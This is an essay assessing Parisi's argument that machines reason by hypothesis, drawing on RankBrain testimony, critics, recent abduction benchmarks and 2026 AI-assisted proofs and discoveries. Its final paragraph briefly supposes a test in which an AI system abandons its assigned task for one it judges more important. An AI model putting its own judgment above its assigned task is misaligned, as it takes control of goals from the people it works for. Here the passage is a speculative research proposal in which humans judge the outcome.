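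ARCHIMEDES is a geometry program that stores a diagram both as an array of pixels and as a set of statements. It adds or moves parts of the diagram and records which areas turn out equal, and in this way finds steps towards demonstrating and generalising Pythagoras's theorem. This comes closest to manipulative abduction, since the program learns by changing a drawing. Parisi sees creativity in it, and there may be some in the choice of constructions, though the theorem was already known.

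These programs mostly come from symbolic AI, in which people write down the theory and the terms a hypothesis can use. Parisi's larger argument is about algorithms that learn from masses of data, including neural networks, which have no written theory or list of permitted hypotheses. She offers two connections between the programs and these algorithms. One is experimental axiomatics, her term for rules that a computation reaches by trial, which she calls an instance of abductive logic. This connection depends on her reading of Chaitin and has the same difficulties. The other is Abductive Concept Learning, which is machine learning, but it learns from logical statements using background knowledge that somebody has supplied. The examples prove that a machine can perform abduction, which many of her opponents would not grant, but they leave open whether a neural network does.

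A footnote to *Reprogramming Decisionism* contains a better link between neural networks and abduction, although Parisi uses it only to explain what depth means in a network. A system is given a picture of a face with one eye in shadow. It detects one eye, then a face, and infers from the face that there is probably a second eye. This fits Peirce's circuit fairly well, because the face is a hypothesis that explains the visible eye, and the second eye is a consequence of that hypothesis. The abduction would still be selective, because training has already supplied the category of face. A sceptic could also say that the system has merely learned that eyes come in pairs. To settle this, one would have to examine what the network computes, which Parisi doesn't do.

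### What Parisi concedes

Parisi is more cautious about whether machines reason by hypothesis than her conclusions suggest. Early in *Critical Computation* she says that hypothetical reasoning "may or may not already be at work" in automated systems, and that automated abduction is found mainly in models for medical diagnosis. She calls the exchanges of concepts among algorithms "rudimentary". Near the end she concedes that automated cognition, even when it works by hypothesis, lacks something Wilfrid Sellars thought reasoning needs.

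Parisi uses "know-how" for a reasoner's grasp of the rules by which its own thinking works, without having to break them down into instructions. A logic program has the rules only as instructions. A neural network can follow a pattern without such instructions, but that doesn't yet amount to knowing the pattern as a rule. This is a large concession, because it means machines lack what separates reasoning from regular behaviour. Yet a page later Parisi writes, without qualification, that automated decisions "are conceptual inferences". Her examples support the earlier, more cautious claim.

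### Machine epistemology

By 2017, Parisi has mostly dropped this caution. In *Reprogramming Decisionism*, she writes of a machine epistemology, a way of knowing that arises from how machines learn and infer. She contrasts it with the work of Claude Shannon, who in the 1940s defined information without regard to a message's content. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, measures small variations in content and context, such as who listens to a song and where. Parisi thinks the result is a form of knowing in its own right, "reasoning through and with uncertainty".

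Its main feature is learning to learn. Parisi means that algorithms in a deep network learn from other algorithms as well as from data, because the hidden layers process one another's results. Engineers usually use the phrase more narrowly, for a system that learns some tasks faster after practicing others. Stacking layers doesn't by itself give an ordinary network this ability. A single training procedure adjusts all the layers together.

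Parisi calls the philosophical consequence of this view "transcendental instrumentality". "Transcendental" is Kant's word for what concerns the conditions of possible knowledge, and she uses it to say that an instrument can exceed its function. She writes that what machines do "does not and should not coincide with the possibilities of machine ...". A network may be used to sort people into targets for propaganda, but a critic who concludes that machine learning is nothing more than that confuses one use of it with its form of reasoning.

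That is a fair warning to critics, but it is less convincing as an account of machines, because almost any tool can do more than its owner has in mind. A gap between actual and possible use shows that somebody could give the machine other aims, not that the machine can revise its aims itself. Parisi seems to see this, because she ends by asking how to turn instrumental reason towards "the re-articulation—rather than the elimination—of aims", and she assigns that task to a new philosophy of technology.

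### RankBrain

Her main example is RankBrain, a system Google added to its search engine in 2015. According to Parisi, recommendation algorithms like Netflix's match people with categories they already prefer, whereas RankBrain deals with searches whose exact terms are missing. It "seeks an explanation for unknown signs" by forming a hypothesis about what the searcher means. To do so, she argues, it has to preserve small amounts of randomness that another system would remove as errors.

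Google's public descriptions of RankBrain fit the first half of this. In Claims Journal's *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (2015), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the Google scientist Greg Corrado explained that RankBrain turns language into vectors, lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Google's *How AI powers great search results* gives the example of a search for the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain. RankBrain has learned from web pages that food chains have to do with animals, so it looks for "apex predator". About 15 percent of each day's searches are new, so a system that only looked up old answers would often fail. Google still lists RankBrain in its guide to ranking systems.

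An observer could call the apex predator case abduction, since supposing that the person wants the term "apex predator" would explain the odd query. The mechanism looks less like abduction. Pandu Nayak, Google's head of search quality, described it in October 2023 when he testified at the trial of the US government's antitrust case (transcript hosted by The Capitol Forum, 2023). RankBrain scores how relevant a document is to a query. If two queries differ only by a synonym, their vectors lie close together, so a document that suits the first will also score well for the second. Nayak calls this "inducing". RankBrain also treats a query as a bag of words, so it does not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

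Several of Parisi's details about RankBrain don't match Google's descriptions of it. She says that RankBrain does not match concepts, but Google says that it matches words to concepts. She describes its algorithms as a set of signals that check links, locations and domain registrations, whereas Nayak describes its score as one signal among many. Neither Google's account nor Nayak's mentions preserving randomness. RankBrain can handle unfamiliar queries because language is regular enough for similar words to end up with similar vectors.

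RankBrain's training data raise a further difficulty for Parisi's distinction between RankBrain and systems that analyse correlations. RankBrain learned from a few months of search logs and from scores that human raters gave to results. Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), a set of internal slides that became evidence in the same case, explains how engineers use such logs. A log records clicks and pauses, but not whether a result was good. Engineers therefore start with a small amount of rated data, see how people behave when a result is good or bad, and use that behaviour to judge other results. Because people are erratic, this method yields only "statistical correlations".

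The slides fit her pragmatism much better. The presenter at Google compares search to a potluck, a meal to which every guest brings a dish, and says that the knowledge behind it "isn't something we create". Everyone who searches adds a little. This illustrates very well both the use-meaning of data and how rules grow out of what people do together. But what people do is not enough to determine which results are good, so Google also needs the raters.

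Nayak testified that for about a decade Google's engineers wrote most ranking functions by hand so that they could find out why something had gone wrong. To keep "a modicum of control" when they adopted deep learning, they fed its scores into a structure they still understood instead of letting it take over the ranking.

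## Do today's AI systems bear the claim out?

RankBrain is a poor test of whether machines can reason by hypothesis, because it only scores documents. Better evidence would be a system that completes Peirce's whole circuit by proposing an explanation nobody gave it, testing that explanation, and dropping it if it fails. Parisi's examples cover only parts of the circuit. Today's language models can at least attempt every step, but some critics argue that no machine of this kind could succeed, or that any apparent success would only be imitation.

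### Can induction get there?

Matteo Pasquinelli, who edited the collection containing Parisi's 2015 essay, argued in a 2017 essay for the journal Glass Bead that neural networks automate statistical induction and therefore cannot invent. A network that learns to recognise apples records how the parts of a picture depend on each other, for instance that a red pixel has red neighbours 80 percent of the time. It links these statistics to the word "apple" without storing a picture of one. It can recognise apples in new pictures because these resemble the training pictures. People choose the training pictures, the categories and the correct outputs, so although the network may find correlations nobody had noticed, it can find them only within those categories.

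Pasquinelli then cites Peirce's view that induction measures how well a theory fits the facts and never originates an idea. Pasquinelli grants that networks come close to "weak abduction", as in medical diagnosis. But he thinks they cannot perform strong abduction, by which he means inventing a scientific law or a metaphor, because it requires connecting things that nobody could connect before.

Pasquinelli and Parisi agree about much of how machine learning works. In his account, training changes how each node of a network computes, and can turn a node from a logical OR into an AND. Information about the world becomes a rule for processing more information, which is close to Parisi's experimental axiomatics. They disagree about whether such rules can ever go beyond the categories in the data.

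Pasquinelli's argument fits an image classifier of 2017 better than a language model. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, while a language model can write any sentence, including an explanation that nobody has written before. He expected a network that tried to invent metaphors to produce comical random text, but this no longer happens. His remaining claim is that recombining learned material cannot yield a new idea, and Peirce seems to have thought otherwise. The media theorist Clemens Apprich quotes Peirce in *Learning How to Learn* (*Computational Culture*, 2025) as saying that the elements of a hypothesis "were in our minds before" and that the insight lies in putting them together.

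The computer scientist Erik Larson draws a stricter conclusion in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). As a review from the Independent Institute summarizes it, his argument is that human-level intelligence requires abduction and nobody knows how to program abduction, so computers do not have human-level intelligence. Larson does not expect more data to help, as he explains in TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, a review with an interview. Someone who sees a wet street on a sunny day and then notices a street-cleaning tanker infers that the tanker wet the street. That is one of a practically unlimited number of possible explanations, and a dataset of past cases might not contain it. He also holds that deduction, induction and abduction are formally distinct, so none can be reduced to another or made by combining the other two. He counts the abductive logic programs of the 1980s and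 1990s as deduction, and Bayesian networks, which calculate how probable various causes are, as "abduction in name only".

The three forms of inference may well be distinct, but a machine's basic steps need not have the same form as the inference it carries out. SOLAR, the software behind meta-level abduction, uses only deduction and still produces hypotheses. Larson could answer that these hypotheses come from a narrow range that people defined. That's fair, but his objection would then be about range, which researchers can measure, rather than logical form. His second premise also has a gap. Nobody knows how to write down rules for good translation either, yet Google Translate improved abruptly in late 2016 when, as Apprich recounts, Google switched it to neural networks.

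### Apprich's missing link

Apprich accepts most of Pasquinelli's description of neural networks but thinks it leaves out part of what learning involves. No algorithm can generalise from data alone. Somebody has to choose the features, the architecture and the goal, and each choice is a guess about what matters. He therefore thinks machine learning has always been abductive, with its guesses hidden. He draws on the information scholar Luke Stark, whose *Artificial intelligence and the conjectural sciences* (2023) argues that many AI analyses are conjectures made after the fact, which people mistake for reliably reproducible truth.

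Apprich proposes the Bayesian belief network as the missing link between deductive and inductive AI. It is a diagram of possible causes and effects, with probabilities attached. Bayes' theorem determines how far the network should revise a hypothesis h when evidence e comes in:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Suppose that 1 percent of patients have a disease, and that 90 percent of those with the disease and 5 percent of those without it develop a rash. The probability that a patient with a rash has the disease is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 percent. The initial guess of 1 percent is stated openly, so a doctor can dispute it, and Apprich values this openness.

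But the network can only weigh diseases that somebody has put into the diagram, so evidence cannot raise the probability of a disease that is missing. This is selective abduction again. Apprich hopes that such networks might also generate new concepts, but he describes them doing nothing close to that. He concedes that causal inference may be too complex for them, and he doubts that today's neural networks can do more than repeat what is already there. He quotes Parisi in support of his other argument, but it is awkward for her because, if the abductions in machine learning are the choices of features and goals, people are making them.

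### Stochastic core, abductive appearance

Pasquinelli and Larson wrote before chatbots became common. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) updates their case. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next, and it writes by repeatedly drawing on those probabilities. This procedure doesn't check sentences against the world. But the training text contains many explanations written by people, so a likely continuation of a puzzling fact is often a sensible explanation of it. In one of the paper's examples, Alice finds Bob unconscious next to a spilt cup of coffee. The model generates two explanations, that he slipped or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and settles on slipping as plausible. Floridi and colleagues conclude that such models appear to reason abductively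 but have a stochastic core, meaning one that works by probabilities.

They define weak abduction as coming up with explanations and strong abduction as choosing the best one. Pasquinelli reserves "strong" for the invention of something new, so a model that ranks known explanations perfectly would meet their definition but not his. They also describe over-abduction, in which a model offers an explanation when the evidence doesn't justify any.

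Floridi and colleagues consider five objections, three of which concern the comparison with abduction. Some critics think the comparison is too generous, because a system without beliefs cannot infer anything. Floridi and colleagues reply that they are comparing only the form of the output, and that the likeness is systematic because it comes from the training text. Other critics find the outputs too incoherent to resemble explanations. Floridi and colleagues accept this for small or badly prompted models but not for the best ones. A third objection is that abduction depends on a grasp of causes, and a model has never seen a fire. They answer that the training text links smoke with fire so often that a model usually gives the right cause anyway.

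Another objection, from the opposite side, is that models outperform people on some tests. Floridi and colleagues attribute this to the many similar problems in the training data, and add that a small change of format can make a model fail. Finally, someone could object that the argument covers only models that predict tokens. Floridi and colleagues agree, but point out that GPT-5.1 is still such a model, since its "reasoning" consists of tokens written to a hidden scratchpad. They think that if engineers one day add an abduction engine, this will only confirm that earlier models lacked one.

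Some of these replies make the thesis very hard to test. According to them, failure shows that a model cannot reason, success shows only that it has met similar problems, and improvement by engineers shows that something was missing. It is also doubtful that the way these models work shows that they cannot reason. Drawing tokens from a probability distribution does not rule out inference any more than the firing of neurons rules it out in people, which is the lesson Parisi takes from Sellars. If a model writes down a hypothesis, derives a consequence, runs a program to check it, and discards the hypothesis when the result is negative, it has completed Peirce's circuit of abduction, deduction and induction, even though it has only predicted tokens.

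Floridi and colleagues also hold that each new GPT added nothing extraordinary except scale and broader data. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) describes a stage of training that this account omits, in which developers reward a model for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. Such a model has learned from whether its answers were right as well as from what people tend to write. Their argument is stronger for a model working without tools, which cannot find out whether Bob slipped.

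### Choosing an explanation and finding one

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent measurement, tested eight language models on 27 sets of tasks. One set gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks what happened in between. The models averaged 84.5 percent when they chose from given explanations and 38.2 percent when they had to write their own. On a set of questions about causes, the average fell from 82.8 to 47.5 percent. Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Guessing between two explanations is right half the time. Another language model marked the written explanations against a reference answer, so a good explanation that differed from the reference could be marked wrong.

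On the easier version, the best models are about as good as people. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) reports that people score 91.4 percent when choosing between explanations in this story task, and Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0 percent on the 50 stories that Salimi and colleagues sampled. When Arthur gave 160 of the stories to 120 people, who had to be quick as well as accurate, they averaged 78.8 percent. On stories that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people scored 48.7 percent, about what guessing would give. Arthur takes the shared mistakes as evidence against simple memorisation, since a model that had memorised the answers should get nearly all of them right. However, Arthur cannot rule out that the stories were in some models' training data.

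Models did much worse at revision. Salimi and colleagues had models name the group behind a series of cyberattacks as evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5 percent of 400 runs, the model named the same group every time, and at least three quarters of those answers were wrong. Only seven runs began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one. Most of the models were small or fast, with their built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so the best systems may do much better. Still, the result is a reason not to count a plausible first guess as reasoning by hypothesis, because the model may never have been open to revising it.

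The experiment closest to Peirce's circuit adapts a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to people in 1960. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) show a model three numbers that fit a hidden rule. The model guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, learns whether they fit, and guesses again, for up to 45 turns. One starting triple is −9, 55, −71. All three numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and one number is a multiple of three. Any of these properties could be the rule. Suppose the rule is that at least one number must be a multiple of three, and the model guesses "all odd". If it tests 3, 5, 7, it learns that they fit, which tells it almost nothing new. Testing 2, 9, 4 would be more useful because those numbers also fit the rule but aren't all odd, so the result would show that the guess is wrong.

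Success rates ranged from 6 percent for a small Qwen model to 73 percent for Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tested numbers that broke their own guessed rule tended to find the correct rule more often. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried instructions that psychologists devised for people, such as thinking of an opposite case. Among models that reason before answering, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent, and Gemini's to 78 percent. In Wason's study, 21 of 29 people eventually found the rule, but they all had the same rule and a 45-minute limit, so the comparison is loose.

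Nobody gave the model a list of candidate rules, and it had to design tests that could disprove its own guess, so this meets most of the standard for evidence. A strict reader of Peirce might still call it induction, since the answer is a general rule about numbers. The concepts involved, such as odd numbers and multiples, were not new.

Finding a hidden cause seems to be harder. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) gave models a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for computation), and a second version in which some rules might differ. The models often noticed a change but struggled to infer which rule had changed, and when several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of them. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally did worse at abduction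 than at deduction. In simpler settings, *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports high accuracy when models had a single hypothesis to find in a small invented world.

These scores count against the claim that machines built on induction cannot form hypotheses at all. They better fit a modest version of Parisi's view, in which machines form hypotheses but often fail to follow them up.

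### Proofs of other people's conjectures

Test puzzles have known answers, so a sceptic can always suspect that something similar was in the training data. This suspicion is weaker for open problems in mathematics, which have no known answers. In early November 2026 a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The Quantum Insider (November 2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the system found the proof on the third day of its run. Roughly, the theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot find the answer with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, confirms that human experts have worked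 through and understood the proof, and that it has been certified by Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The training data cannot have contained this proof, though they may have contained the techniques. Floridi and colleagues' explanation of success by familiarity therefore has to be broadened considerably, from exposure to similar problems to exposure to the materials for a new solution, which human mathematicians also have. Lean, a separate tool, also supplies the kind of verification that Floridi and colleagues say a language model lacks.

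OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026 supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reports that the manuscripts offer solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore made at least some progress on about one problem in eleven, mostly without further human guidance.

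But people supplied the problems in all of this work. A mathematician who proposes a conjecture has to notice a pattern, state a claim that would account for it, and judge that the claim is worth trying to prove. This is close to abduction as Peirce described it. Proving somebody else's conjecture is a different task, though it usually takes guesswork too, since most promising routes fail. The system probably made and dropped many guesses, but the finished proof is a deduction and does not show them. The mathematical results therefore support Parisi less directly than they support Fazi, who holds that following rules can produce something new.

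### The enzyme and the question of guidance

A biological discovery could be a better test, because a claim about what a stretch of DNA does is a hypothesis that the sequence alone cannot prove. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reported that the system's function was still unknown in early October. The agents had produced a lead, but the experiments that could explain it had not yet been done.

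It is also unclear how much of the lead came from the agents. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the company did not train Claude on user transcripts and its biology team cannot see them. This addresses the suspicion of leaked data, but not how much people guided the search. If people told the agents which patterns to look for, the abduction was at least partly human, and the agents did the searching. Until someone publishes a full record of the instructions,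 the case is weak evidence for machine abduction, even if the enzyme proves useful.

### Problems that machines did not choose

Parisi was right to say in 2016 that critics underestimated what automated reasoning might become. The proofs of 2026 show that computers can produce results their makers didn't already know. The number puzzles also give some support to the claim in *Critical Computation* that machines can infer by hypothesis. They don't support her explanation of how machines do this, because none of these systems needs an incomputable number to work.

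Parisi's case against instrumental reason depends on a separate question, whether a machine can revise its ends. Jhaveri and colleagues told the models to find a rule, and OpenAI supplied the list of problems. A system that sets out to prove a lemma has in a sense given itself a goal, but only as a means to a theorem that someone else wanted. Apprich observes that people have mainly used machine learning to solve problems rather than to find them, and the recent successes, though impressive, are almost entirely in solving problems.

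A fair test would let a system drop its assigned question if it found reasons to think another mattered more. People would then have to judge whether those reasons were good. Leaving the task would not be enough, since a fault can change what a machine does without giving it a new purpose.
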